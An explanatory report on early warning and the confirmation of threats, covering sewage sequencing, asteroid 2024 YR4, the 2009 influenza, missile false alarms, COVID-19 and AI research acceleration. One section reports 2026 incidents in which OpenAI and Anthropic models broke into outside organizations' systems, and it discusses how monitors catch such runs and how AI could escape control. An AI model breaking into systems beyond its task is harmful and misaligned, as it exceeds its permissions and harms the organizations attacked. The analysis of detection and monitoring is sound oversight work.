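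Testing sewage could reveal an outbreak without waiting for a doctor to suspect one. Infected people shed many viruses in their waste, sometimes before they feel ill, and one sample can cover a whole town. A standard test detects the genetic material of a particular virus, so it can't reveal one that nobody has thought to test for. Untargeted sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, and software searches them for known pathogens or unfamiliar sequences that are becoming more common. Hospitals can use the same method on blood from a patient whose fever has no obvious cause.

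The time saved depends on how soon doctors would have noticed the threat anyway. In Uganda in 2025, detection took only ten days, so detecting it three days sooner would have met the seven-day target. In 2022, detection took 43 days, so far more time could have been saved.

An invented example shows in which outbreaks sewage testing would help most. A new virus infects one person in a city of a million, and the number of people ever infected doubles every four days. Serious illness, when it occurs, begins ten days after infection, and doctors recognize a new disease at the tenth serious case. Sewage testing can detect the virus once a given share of the city has been infected, and the laboratory takes seven days to report the result.

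| People infected who become seriously ill | Doctors recognize the disease | Sewage test that needs 1 in 1,000 people infected | Sewage test that needs 1 in 10,000 infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | Day 27 | Day 47 | Day 34 |
| 1 in 10 | Day 37 | Day 47 | Day 34 |
| 1 in 100 | Day 50 | Day 47 | Day 34 |

If half of those infected become seriously ill, as with an Ebola-like disease, doctors notice the outbreak before either sewage test detects it. If only one in a hundred does, the virus spreads widely before hospitals see ten cases, and the more sensitive test saves 16 days. Sewage sequencing is therefore most useful against diseases that are mild in most people and spread unnoticed.

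Greater sensitivity quickly becomes expensive. Reading twice as much genetic material lets a laboratory find a virus at roughly half the concentration, and so one doubling time earlier, which is four days here. Gaining 16 days that way would take 16 times as much sequencing. Cutting the laboratory's reporting time from seven days to two would save five days at any level of sensitivity, and might well be cheaper.

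### AI incidents in July 2026

According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, noticed that an AI agent had broken into its systems and disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI recognized on July 20 that its own models were responsible. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic discovered on July 24 that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations, in incidents dating back to April. The two organizations it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

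Sources give different dates for the OpenAI case. OpenAI's report puts the start of the main attack at July 8. Hugging Face's reconstruction puts it at July 9, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf had earlier told Reuters it was July 11, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. It is also unclear when Hugging Face detected the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, says "earlier this week," but Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* relays a report that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it. The attack ended on Monday, July 13, which would put detection on Saturday, July 11.

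OpenAI says it first contacted Hugging Face on July 17, as a customer asking about its own data, but Reuters' sources said the two companies first spoke on July 20. OpenAI (2026) said on July 21 that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but did not say when. In a later report, OpenAI dated the internal alert to July 19, three days after Hugging Face's public disclosure, and accepted that earlier signals could have led to a faster response.

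Hugging Face was able to stop the activity on its own servers without knowing who was behind it. Only OpenAI could investigate the models, so for that purpose the detection phase lasted until July 20. An event can have two detection times when the people able to respond work for different organizations.

In Anthropic's case, the record had existed since April in stored transcripts of the company's tests, but nobody there recognized what some of them contained until OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted a review. The review began on July 23 and found all three incidents by the next day. Faster detection required searching the existing transcripts sooner, not recording more data. Anthropic acknowledges that both it and its testing partner could have reviewed them more thoroughly.

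### Earlier alarms and false alarms

Looking sooner and acting on weaker evidence both produce more false alarms. Anthropic's review covered 141,006 test runs, six of which were part of the three incidents. A monitor that caught all six and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the others would have produced about 141 false alarms, so only 4% of its alarms would have been real. If it wrongly flagged one in a hundred, it would have produced about 1,410 false alarms. Staff can check 147 flagged runs in a reasonable time, but they may become less careful when nearly every alarm is false.

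Asteroid surveys face a similar choice in how many times to photograph the same patch of sky in one night. Two images are enough to show that a dot has moved, while four make it easier to rule out a camera flaw or a chance alignment of unrelated dots. But the extra images leave less time for the rest of the sky. In the 2016 simulations, requiring four detections instead of two lowered the share of 140-meter asteroids that Rubin would find in ten years from 63% to 59%.

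Confirming a positive sewage test makes a warning more reliable but delays it. Suppose a country tests 100 sites every week, and one test in a thousand wrongly indicates a dangerous new virus. That makes 5,200 tests and about five false alarms a year, while a real pandemic might come once in several decades. If officials wait for a second positive result from the same site a week later, and the errors are independent, false alarms fall to about one every 190 years. But during that week, the outbreak in the invented city would have grown more than threefold. The errors also may not be independent, since a contaminated laboratory could spoil both samples.

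It is better to let the first alarm trigger only a quick check that causes little disruption. Health officials can retest a stored sample within a day or two without closing any schools, and an astronomer can ask a colleague to point another telescope at a suspicious dot the same night. Both can therefore tolerate many false alarms. Officers watching for missiles, however, have only minutes to check an alarm.

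## Confirming the threat and measuring it

After an alarm, observers still have to establish whether the threat is real and determine its size and type. Characterization ends when they know enough about both to choose a response. The answers can come months apart, and in either order. Astronomers ruled out an Earth impact by asteroid 2024 YR4 a month before they measured its size. In 2009, a laboratory identified a new influenza virus about two weeks after the first patient fell ill, but epidemiologists took most of a year to work out how deadly it was. A missile-warning display can show the size of an apparent attack before anyone has confirmed that it is real.

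### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A survey telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on December 27, 2024, two days after it passed the Earth at 2.2 times the distance of the Moon. Observers in Arizona, Australia and Japan confirmed it within hours. Three centers calculate the risk of asteroid impacts, at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), at ESA and in Italy. They soon put the chance of an impact on December 22, 2032 at about 0.05%, according to Borzych's *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025), a review for NASA.

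An asteroid's estimated impact probability usually falls as observations accumulate, but the estimate for 2024 YR4 rose for more than seven weeks. By January 21, JPL's estimate was 0.55%. Soon afterward JPL had 0.5%, the Italian center 0.89% and ESA 0.99%. Farnocchia (2025), in *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, records that the centers met to compare how they weighted observations, which ones they rejected and how they handled timing errors. They decided that small differences were acceptable but that all three should cross 1% at the same time, which they did on January 27. Their agreement that day was therefore partly arranged, and all three relied on the same observations. They could catch each other's calculation errors, but they needed observations from a second telescope to detect a bias in the first one's measurements.

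NASA notified other American agencies on the evening of January 28. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which coordinates observers around the world, issued its first notification outside an exercise on January 29, and the United Nations passed it to member states the next day. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) gave an impact probability of 1.3% and a diameter of 40 to 90 meters. It warned that the probability could reach a few tens of percent before the asteroid faded from view in April, although a fall below 1% was more likely. If astronomers still didn't know by then whether the asteroid would hit, they would have to wait until June 2028 to observe it again from the ground, four and a half years before the possible impact.

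Moonlight stopped all observations of the asteroid from February 9 to 15 (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, 2026). When the sky was dark enough again, the asteroid was so faint that astronomers needed larger telescopes. On February 18, JPL's estimate of the impact probability peaked at 3.1%, while ESA's was 2.8% and the Italian center's was 2.3%. The next day, observations from the Very Large Telescope in Chile halved ESA's estimate, which fell to 0.16% by February 21 (ESA, *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*, 2025). IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) gave a probability of 0.004% on February 24, 59 days after the discovery.

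Radar might have settled the matter in the first week or so. It measures an asteroid's distance very precisely, but only when the asteroid is close. The Goldstone radar in California could have observed 2024 YR4 until December 29 at the latest, before anyone at NASA knew that it deserved special attention. The more powerful Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico could have observed it for longer, but its telescope collapsed in 2020. Lance Benner, a radar specialist at JPL, told Borzych that observations from Arecibo would probably have led to the asteroid's removal from the risk list early on.

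Old photographs can have the same effect. A small error in an asteroid's orbital period shifts its predicted position further with every orbit, so a single image from years earlier can correct the period and make the forecast more precise. In 2004, the asteroid Apophis reached an impact probability of almost 3%, but Micheli and colleagues note that the alert lasted only a few days, because astronomers found images of it taken three months before its discovery. Astronomers also searched for earlier images of the asteroid 2024 YR4 but found no reliable ones from before December 25, 2024. *2024 YR4* (2026) has since reported possible images from 2016.

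### Why the probability rose before it collapsed

Astronomers quickly learned the plane of 2024 YR4's orbit, but they were much less sure how far along the orbit it would be on a given day. Its possible positions on December 22, 2032 therefore formed a long, thin line through space, and the Earth lay on that line. The Earth moves by its own width every seven minutes, so a direct hit would become a miss if the asteroid reached the crossing point ten minutes early or late.

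As a simplification, suppose the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere on the line. If the line has length L and the Earth has diameter D, the probability of an impact is

P ≈ D / L.

The Earth is about 12,756 kilometers wide, so each published probability implies a length.

| Date | Chance of impact | Implied length of the line |
|---|---|---|
| December 27, 2024 | 0.05% | 26 million km |
| January 21, 2025 | 0.55% | 2.3 million km |
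| January 27 | 1% | 1.3 million km |
| January 29 | 1.3% | 980,000 km |
| February 18 | 3.1% | 410,000 km |
| February 24 | 0.004% | The line no longer reaches the Earth |

New observations ruled out some of the possible positions and shortened the line, so the Earth took up a growing share of what remained. In late February, observations ruled out the section that contained the Earth, and the probability of impact fell sharply.

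The real calculation differs in two ways. Positions near the middle of the line are more likely than those at the ends, so the probability fell over several days as the Earth moved into the tail of the distribution. The Earth's gravity also pulls in some asteroids that would otherwise narrowly miss. 2024 YR4 would have approached at 13 kilometers per second and struck at 17, which makes the effective target about 17/13 times as wide as the Earth. All the lengths in the table should therefore be about 30% greater, but the pattern is the same.

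A rise in the impact probability is not a sign that it will keep rising. Imagine 100 asteroids, each with a 1% chance of impact and a line of possible positions 1.3 million kilometers long. Better observations shorten every line to 410,000 kilometers, or 32% of its former length. For about 32 of the asteroids, the shorter line still contains the Earth, and the probability rises to 3.1%. For the other 68, it drops to zero. On average, one of the original 100 will hit, and it will be among the 32. ESA (2025) told the public on February 18 that the rise was "an expected result," which is true of an asteroid whose line still contains the Earth. But most asteroids that reach 1% would never reach 3%, and if analysts expected the probability to rise on average, they should have quoted a higher one at the start.

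Officials also could not tell from the current probability whether an answer was two weeks or three years away. For that, they needed simulations of future observations. On February 4, Farnocchia showed that the probability would most likely drop below 0.1% before the asteroid disappeared from view, but that in the worst case it would exceed 20%.

### The asteroid's size, and the Moon

When IAWN withdrew its warning, astronomers still knew only that 2024 YR4 was between 40 and 90 meters across. At the same density, an asteroid's mass is proportional to the cube of its diameter, so the largest object in that range would hit with about 11 times the energy of the smallest at the same speed. A government planning an evacuation would have wanted a better estimate of the asteroid's size.

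It could have had one sooner. NASA's infrared telescope in Hawaii could observe the asteroid until January 2, and its astronomers already had observing time they could have used, but they didn't know about the asteroid's hazard rating. Astronomers who calculate orbits routinely check the risk lists, but those who measure size and composition generally don't, and no automatic system alerted them. NASA and IAWN have since experimented with an automatic alert system, beginning with another asteroid, 2025 FA22, in April 2025.

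The James Webb Space Telescope first observed the asteroid on March 8, but a malfunction prevented it from taking the mid-infrared images needed to estimate the size. It succeeded 89 days after the discovery, on March 26, and IAWN's *2024 YR4* gives the resulting diameter as 60 ± 7 meters. This measurement reduced the uncertainty in mass from a factor of 11 to about two. By then, observations with other telescopes had shown that the asteroid rotated once every 19.5 minutes and was probably stony.

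The line of possible positions had moved off the Earth but still crossed the Moon, where an impact could throw debris toward satellites. The probability of a lunar impact then rose in the same way, from NASA's estimate of 1.7% in late February 2025 to 3.8% after the March observations and about 4% in June. By then the asteroid was too faint for any ground-based telescope to detect.

*JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) describes how Webb found the asteroid again on February 18 and 26, 2026, when it was fainter than any near-Earth object previously detected. The paper gives positions along the line as distances from a point level with the Earth. To hit the Moon, the asteroid had to be between −260,500 and −257,870 kilometers. Before the new observations, the best estimate was −269,000 kilometers with a standard deviation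 of 23,000, and a normal distribution with those values gives a 4.2% chance of falling in that range. Afterward, the estimate was −280,610 kilometers with a standard deviation of 720, so the nearest position that would hit the Moon was 28 standard deviations away. On March 5, 2026, NASA and ESA announced that the probability of a lunar impact was zero.

Astronomers took eight weeks to rule out an asteroid impact on the Earth in 2032, and 14 months to rule out the same asteroid hitting the Moon that day. More staff or money would have done little to shorten most of the longer wait, because the asteroid was out of sight. Without the Webb telescope, that wait would have been two years longer.

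### The 2009 influenza pandemic

Observers may confirm the threat from a new disease quickly and then struggle to measure it. On April 15 and 17, 2009, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention identified the same new influenza virus in two California children who had not been in contact with each other or with pigs, which strongly suggested that the virus was spreading between people. Within a week, laboratories had found it in patients from Mexico. The World Health Organization declared a Public Health Emergency of International Concern on April 25 and a pandemic on June 11. The June declaration meant that the virus was spreading widely in more than one region. Estimates of how many infected people would die varied enormously, and the declaration did not depend on them.

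| Date in 2009 | Evidence | Share who died |
|---|---|---|
| April 23 | 59 deaths among 854 pneumonia patients in Mexico City | 7% |
| Mid-May | Estimated infections in Mexico, with confirmed and suspected deaths | 0.4% |
| June 11 | 144 deaths among 28,774 laboratory-confirmed cases worldwide | 0.5% |
| December | Estimated number of Americans with symptoms | 0.007% to 0.048% |

The highest figure is a thousand times the lowest, mainly because each row divides the deaths by a different group of people. Pneumonia patients were already seriously ill, and laboratories mostly tested people sick enough to see a doctor. For the May estimate, in *Pandemic Potential of a Strain of Influenza A (H1N1)* (2009), Fraser and colleagues tried to include unreported infections, and estimated that about 23,000 people in Mexico had caught the virus (range 6,000 to 32,000). In December, the estimate by Presanis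 and colleagues in *The Severity of Pandemic H1N1 Influenza in the United States* (2009) still had a sevenfold range, because they had two ways of estimating how many people had been mildly ill.

The delay between illness and death can make early estimates of the fatality rate too low. During a growing epidemic, the deaths reported today belong to a smaller, earlier group of patients. If cases double every week and deaths come two weeks after diagnosis, dividing today's deaths by today's cases gives a quarter of the true rate. Health workers also miss mild cases, which pushes the estimate up. The size of each error is unknown at first, so an early figure may be too high or too low.

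How soon the severity became clear depends on what officials needed to know. By mid-May, Fraser and colleagues had found that the virus appeared less deadly than the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, though they thought it comparable to the 1957 virus. That was arguably enough to justify making a vaccine, but not to judge whether months of school closures would do more good than harm. The much lower American estimates did not appear until December, after the autumn wave had peaked in the United States. A study published in 2012 put the worldwide death toll at about 284,000, some 15 times the laboratory-confirmed count, and estimated that 80% of those who died were under 65. Seasonal influenza kills mostly older people, so a fatality rate alone would have been a poor guide to who needed protection.

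Testing blood samples from a cross-section of the public can shorten this phase, since antibodies reveal infections in people who never saw a doctor. Antibodies take a couple of weeks to develop, however, and health agencies need a sampling plan and a reliable test. They can prepare the plan before an outbreak, but they can't develop the test until they have a sample of the virus.

### Missile warnings

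On the morning of November 9, 1979, screens at the North American air defense headquarters in Colorado and at other command centers showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The data came from a training scenario that had entered the live warning system. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles, and dismissed the alarm after about six minutes. By then fighter aircraft had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had left without him.

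The screens showed the scale of the supposed attack immediately, but it took six minutes to find out whether it was real. Six minutes is about a fifth of the half-hour flight of an intercontinental missile, and more than half the flight of a submarine-launched missile that takes ten minutes to arrive.

The American rule that two kinds of sensor must agree, known as dual phenomenology, works because the sensors rely on different physical effects. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, while radars bounce radio waves off the missile itself. Something that causes a false alarm in one is unlikely to cause one in the other at the same moment. If each system wrongly indicated an attack for ten minutes once a year, at random, the two errors would overlap about once in 26,000 years. But the rule delays confirmation, because a radar can't detect a missile until it has risen above the horizon,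 several minutes after launch.

The calculation holds only if the errors are independent. In 1979 the false data entered a computer that processed information from the sensors, so two screens fed by that computer could have agreed and both been wrong. The officers had to check the sensors directly. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused two more false alarms by replacing zeros in the missile count with other digits, and again the sensors detected no missiles.

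The reported size of an attack can also be evidence about whether it is real. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he did not believe that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The satellites had in fact mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket exhaust. Petrov's reasoning saved minutes, but it would have been wrong if someone had launched a few missiles by accident or without authority. It also would not have exposed the 1979 false alarm, which looked like the large attack that planners expected.

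### AI research at Anthropic

AI systems could become hard to control sooner than expected if they speed up the research that produces their successors. Anthropic assesses this possibility in its published risk reports and has set an early warning threshold for it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed those reports and found in May that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up before AI could do all the research alone.

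The public version of the next report, released in August, put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version that METR read expressed more uncertainty, with a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two." In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

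METR needed access to Anthropic to investigate further. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked there from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the access the company had begun to give METR as "employee-like," but Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models.

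METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate rests largely on an index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025, the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that judgment highly uncertain.

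The lowest of those results would mean hardly any acceleration, so even the conclusion that the effect is real depends somewhat on the method. Outsiders can't easily resolve the disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. For 2024 YR4, by contrast, the observations were public, and Japan's space agency calculated similar probabilities with its own software.

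An asteroid's orbit stays almost the same while astronomers measure it, but what METR was measuring also changed during its 11-week assessment. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, Anthropic's models would have improved as much in those 11 weeks as they used to in 21. METR published its verdict on the July 15 models 16 weeks after that date.

On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies to either an observed or an expected speed-up. Anthropic based its statement on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

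Astronomers also rely on predictions, but the asteroid already exists and gravity determines its path. A future AI model's abilities will depend partly on choices its developers have not yet made. To confirm a threat from such a model, evaluators would have to check several separate claims.

| Claim | Evidence by November 2026 | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Progress has sped up | METR's estimate of about two times, with results from 1.1 to 2.9 | More months of data, including work without clear right answers |
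| AI is the main cause | METR's tentative figure of 80% | Comparing similar research teams with and without AI |
| The speed-up will continue | METR found no obvious bottleneck in the next year | A forecast with a number and a date |
| The resulting models will be dangerous | METR and Anthropic judged the risk from the July models low | Testing each new model before the company relies on it |

Evidence for the first two claims does not establish the last, since faster research could also produce safer models. The forecast needs a date so that evidence can count against it. If a company predicted that its models would be improving at three times the old pace by a certain month, and they were not, it would have reason to lower its estimate of the threat, as astronomers did in February 2025. Waiting for direct proof of the last claim is riskier, because the clearest proof that a model can escape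 human control would be a model that had done so, and by then it would be too late to prevent the escape.

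## Deciding on a response

The decision phase ends when someone with authority commits to a response. An alarm doesn't end it, because officials can receive an alarm and still do nothing.

In military missile warning, different people assess the threat and choose the response. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, describes a partly redacted 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces. Warning crews have to detect an event against background noise such as the aurora or solar glare, work out whether it threatens the United States, its forces or its allies, and notify the command centers.

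How good the evidence must be still depends on the response. Commanders whose troops are within reach of short-range missiles want the fastest possible warning and accept more false alarms, because troops who take cover unnecessarily lose only a few minutes. For warnings that could lead to a nuclear launch, the instruction requires "unambiguous" information.

### The warning-response problem

In 1997 the political scientist Alexander George and Jane Holl, who directed a Carnegie commission on preventing deadly conflict, described a "warning-response problem" in wars and mass violence. Governments often had warning but did not use it, so better intelligence alone would not have helped.

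George and Holl gave several reasons why officials delay responding to a warning. Early signs are ambiguous, and officials remember similar signs that came to nothing. Other crises take up their attention. A warning may also contradict a policy they have publicly defended. An official who accepts a warning must then choose between unattractive options, and asking for more information postpones that choice.

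When a warning is ambiguous, officials can take steps short of a full response. They can collect more information, draw up options and work out the deadline for choosing each one, without committing to any of them. Ignored warnings are easy to find after a disaster, when everyone knows which ones were right. To show that officials missed an opportunity, a critic also has to show that a response was available, that it would probably have worked, and that the evidence at the time justified its cost.

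### The thirty minutes of a missile attack

Officials would certainly notice a warning of nuclear attack, but an American president would have hardly any time to consider it before deciding whether to launch under attack. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) gives the flight time as 30 minutes for missiles from the other side of the world and 15 for missiles from submarines closer by. The decision and several other steps have to fit into that time.

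Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* describes the sequence from detecting a missile attack to launching a response. Satellites detect a launch almost at once, and ground stations pass the data to command centers in Colorado, Nebraska and the Pentagon. Radars can pick up the incoming missiles about ten minutes after launch, depending on where they came from. If the president orders a launch, the Pentagon's command center can send the order within a minute, and U.S. missiles can leave their silos as little as two minutes after their crews receive it. Blair puts the whole launch sequence at under five minutes, while Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023) say in *Prove It Before You Use It* that planners allowed at least five.

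| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Satellite detection | Almost none |
| Assessment | Until at least minute 10, if officers wait for radar |
| Briefing the president | As little as 30 seconds |
| Presidential decision | Whatever remains |
| Sending the order and launching silo missiles | 3 to 5 minutes |

The president would have at most about 15 minutes to decide. That estimate leaves out the time officers would need to interpret the radar data and the time aides would need to wake the president and connect the call.

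Published estimates of the president's share are all lower. Brown, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, starts with a flight time of 30 minutes and subtracts two for launching silo missiles or twelve for submarine missiles. That leaves 28 or 18 minutes for the warning system and the president together, and Brown quotes a maximum of twelve for the president alone. The Japan Times (2017) reported that Blair estimated at most ten minutes for an attack by 100 Russian missiles. Knight-Boyle gives less than ten. In the 2018 article, Blair wrote that the president might have six minutes or less in some high-threat situations. Lewis estimates two or three minutes at best in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*

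These figures measure different things. Knight-Boyle starts counting when the president first hears of a possible attack, so the ten minutes include the briefing. Blair's six minutes start after the briefing. Lewis deducts the time needed to confirm that an attack is under way and rule out a false alarm. If the upper limit is 15 minutes, a president gets twelve minutes when the remaining assessment and telephone calls take three, six when they take nine, and two or three when they take over twelve. The disagreement is therefore largely about how quickly other people would complete the assessment and calls.

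Estimates of decision time also depend partly on whether they include minutes when the evidence is incomplete. A president who joined the call three minutes after launch, on satellite data alone, could have more than 20 minutes before the last moment for ordering a launch, but would have no radar confirmation for the first seven. Counting those seven minutes as decision time gives a longer estimate than counting them as characterization.

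An attack from submarines leaves much less time. The launch sequence takes five of the fifteen minutes of flight, and four minutes of assessment and briefing would leave the president six. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs about having six minutes to decide how to respond to "a blip on a radar scope."

All of these deadlines apply to silo missiles or to a president who may not survive. American submarines need about 15 minutes to fire, by both Blair's and Knight-Boyle's estimates, but their crews can wait until after the attack.

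### How the president would use the time

The military uses two separate conference calls, one to assess the threat and one to choose a response. According to Knight-Boyle, officials first hold an emergency conference to find out what is happening, bringing in more senior people as the evidence grows. Once the president wants to discuss nuclear strikes, the Pentagon command center convenes a decision conference. In a massive surprise attack, the president would probably join the first call immediately.

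Planners prepare strike options in advance and keep them up to date, and a military aide carries them in a briefcase. Jimmy Carter complained that the original version was too dense for a quick decision, so officials reduced it to a simpler list, which one former aide compared to a Denny's breakfast menu. Planners can also design a small new strike during a crisis, but a new plan involving hundreds of weapons would take too long, partly because lawyers have to review it.

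A short menu saves time by limiting the choice to what planners expected. The president can also reject every option and wait, although Blair argues that the procedure discourages this. Officers follow checklists expecting the president to authorize retaliation at once, and insiders call the resulting pressure "jamming." In exercises and real incidents over the decade before 2018, Blair writes, the call often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes none of them joined, leaving the president alone with the head of Strategic Command.

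Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security describes one experiment and two controlled observations that put participants through a simulated nuclear crisis in virtual reality to test how people decide under these conditions. The results led the researchers to doubt that any president would weigh the consequences as American policy assumes. A simulation is weak evidence about any particular president because it can't reproduce the fear of a real attack or a president's experience, but the policy's assumption has never had a real test either.

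### Four ways to relieve the pressure

Chambers and colleagues argue that taking longer to decide is useful only if it leads to a better decision. They list four ways to reduce the harm that rushing can cause.

| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| Gain time for gathering information and deliberating | Spot an enemy's preparations before the launch |
| Use the available time better | Train advisers every year in simulated crises |
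| Reduce the perceived need to act quickly | Build forces and command links that can survive an attack |
| Give up the option of launching quickly | Alter missiles so that preparing them takes hours or days |

They recommend pursuing all of these except giving up the option. Their main reason is deterrence. If Russia were confident of destroying American silo missiles on the ground, it could be more optimistic about a first strike. The chance that the United States would launch the missiles in time makes the result harder to predict.

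Chambers and colleagues also worry about a crisis beginning after the United States had taken its missiles off alert. The United States would want to return them to alert, and Russia might want to attack before it finished. Crews who no longer trained for immediate launch could also lose proficiency and make mistakes when they returned to alert. Chambers and colleagues write that officers identified every past false alarm before it led to a presidential decision on using nuclear weapons.

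Blair agrees that the Cold War's close calls never reached the president, but writes that presidents have since been notified of ambiguous threats several times. There are more missile launches to track, and it has become harder to judge which are dangerous. A good record of stopping false alarms below the president's level is weak evidence of how a president would respond to one.

In a 1979 memorandum, William Odom, then a lieutenant colonel on the Carter White House's national security staff, raised more basic objections to a quick launch (National Security Archive, 2019). He argued that warning systems were not good enough to justify one, and that American missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos" because the Soviet missiles would already be on their way.

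Falcone and colleagues cite simulations in which hundreds of American silo missiles survive a first strike. If the simulations are right, a president who waits would lose far fewer missiles than the phrase "use them or lose them" implies. Chambers and colleagues also describe American forces as highly survivable and consider it extremely unlikely that a president would need to launch before impact. The two sides therefore mostly agree that the United States could retaliate after an attack, but disagree about whether the threat of a fast launch deters Russia enough to justify the risk of a mistaken launch.

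Blair would eliminate silo missiles and launch on warning, and rely on submarines, which can wait months for instructions. Brown proposes changing the president's guidance to the military so that planners assume retaliation will come days after an attack and prepare options accordingly. Some weapons would remain on alert, but their purpose would be to give the president time to confirm the attack's size and origin.

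### An order the president can take back

*A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (Winnefeld, 2019) proposes an alternative in which the president could order a retaliation that begins only after a few hours. Submarines, bombers already in the air and any surviving silo missiles would carry it out. Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded North American air defense, calls this "decide under attack."

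If the warning proved false, the president could cancel the order, since no warheads would have landed and the command system would still work. If the attack was real and killed the president, the forces would carry out the order anyway. An unsure president would no longer have to choose between launching at once, which could start a nuclear war by mistake, and doing nothing, which could leave a real attack unanswered.

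The delay lets officials keep checking the threat after they give the order, although they have no more time to give it. The plan would also keep the missiles on alert, avoiding the race to ready them that worries Chambers and colleagues.

Winnefeld acknowledges that the plan could still fail. A false alarm would have to lead to a delayed order, and the president would then have to die or lose contact with the forces before canceling it, with no successor available. He considers that combination extremely unlikely. Falcone and colleagues, who support the plan, point out that an attacker could try to cause this deliberately by feeding false signals into several warning systems and then cutting communications. The events would then no longer be independent, so multiplying their small probabilities would understate the danger.

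Winnefeld acknowledges that waiting would also mean losing most of the targeted silo missiles in a real attack. He would keep the option to launch immediately for a president who is certain, so some of the present time pressure would remain.

### COVID-19, December 2019 to March 2020

In the COVID-19 pandemic, officials had weeks rather than minutes.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late December 2019 | Doctors in Wuhan, China, report patients with unexplained pneumonia |
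| December 31 | Wuhan's health authority announces 27 cases, and the World Health Organization (WHO) learns of them |
| January 11, 2020 | Chinese scientists publish the genome of a new coronavirus |
| January 20 | Chinese officials confirm that it spreads between people |
| January 22 and 23 | WHO's emergency committee meets and cannot agree on a Public Health Emergency of International Concern (PHEIC) |
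| January 23 | China locks down Wuhan |
| January 30 | The committee meets again, and WHO declares a PHEIC |
| March 11 | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic |

The detection stage for COVID-19 was over by the end of December 2019. By about January 23, governments knew that the virus spread between people, that it could kill, and that China considered it serious enough to close a city of 11 million. They did not know how many infected people would die or how often people without symptoms passed the virus on. They arguably knew too little to justify closing schools and shops, but they knew enough to justify buying protective equipment, expanding testing and preparing hospitals.

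The emergency committee had to answer yes or no. Several members thought it was too early to say yes, and the committee complained in its statement that the PHEIC was too "restrictive and binary" and suggested an intermediate alert level. The eight days between the first meeting and the declaration were a delay in raising the formal alarm. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the international response for WHO's member states in 2021, concluded that WHO could have declared the emergency on January 22.

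WHO first called COVID-19 a pandemic on March 11, 2020, 41 days after declaring it a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). The PHEIC was already the highest alarm in the international rules, and "pandemic" had no legal meaning in them at the time, though critics often describe the March announcement as a late alarm. When WHO declared the PHEIC, it knew of 98 cases outside China, in 18 countries. By March 11 it knew of 37,364, about 380 times as many. That is equivalent to doubling every five days, although some of the increase came from wider testing.

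The Independent Panel called February 2020 a lost month. Too many governments waited to see how the disease would develop and acted only when their hospitals were filling up. Several of George and Holl's reasons apply. The evidence was incomplete, the available measures were expensive, and officials remembered that critics had accused WHO of overreacting to the 2009 influenza pandemic.

WHO's member states have since added a level of alert above the public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). This "pandemic emergency" took effect in September 2025. It may attract attention that the PHEIC did not, but a government that ignored the PHEIC in January 2020 could ignore the new alert too, since neither requires it to close schools or order tests.

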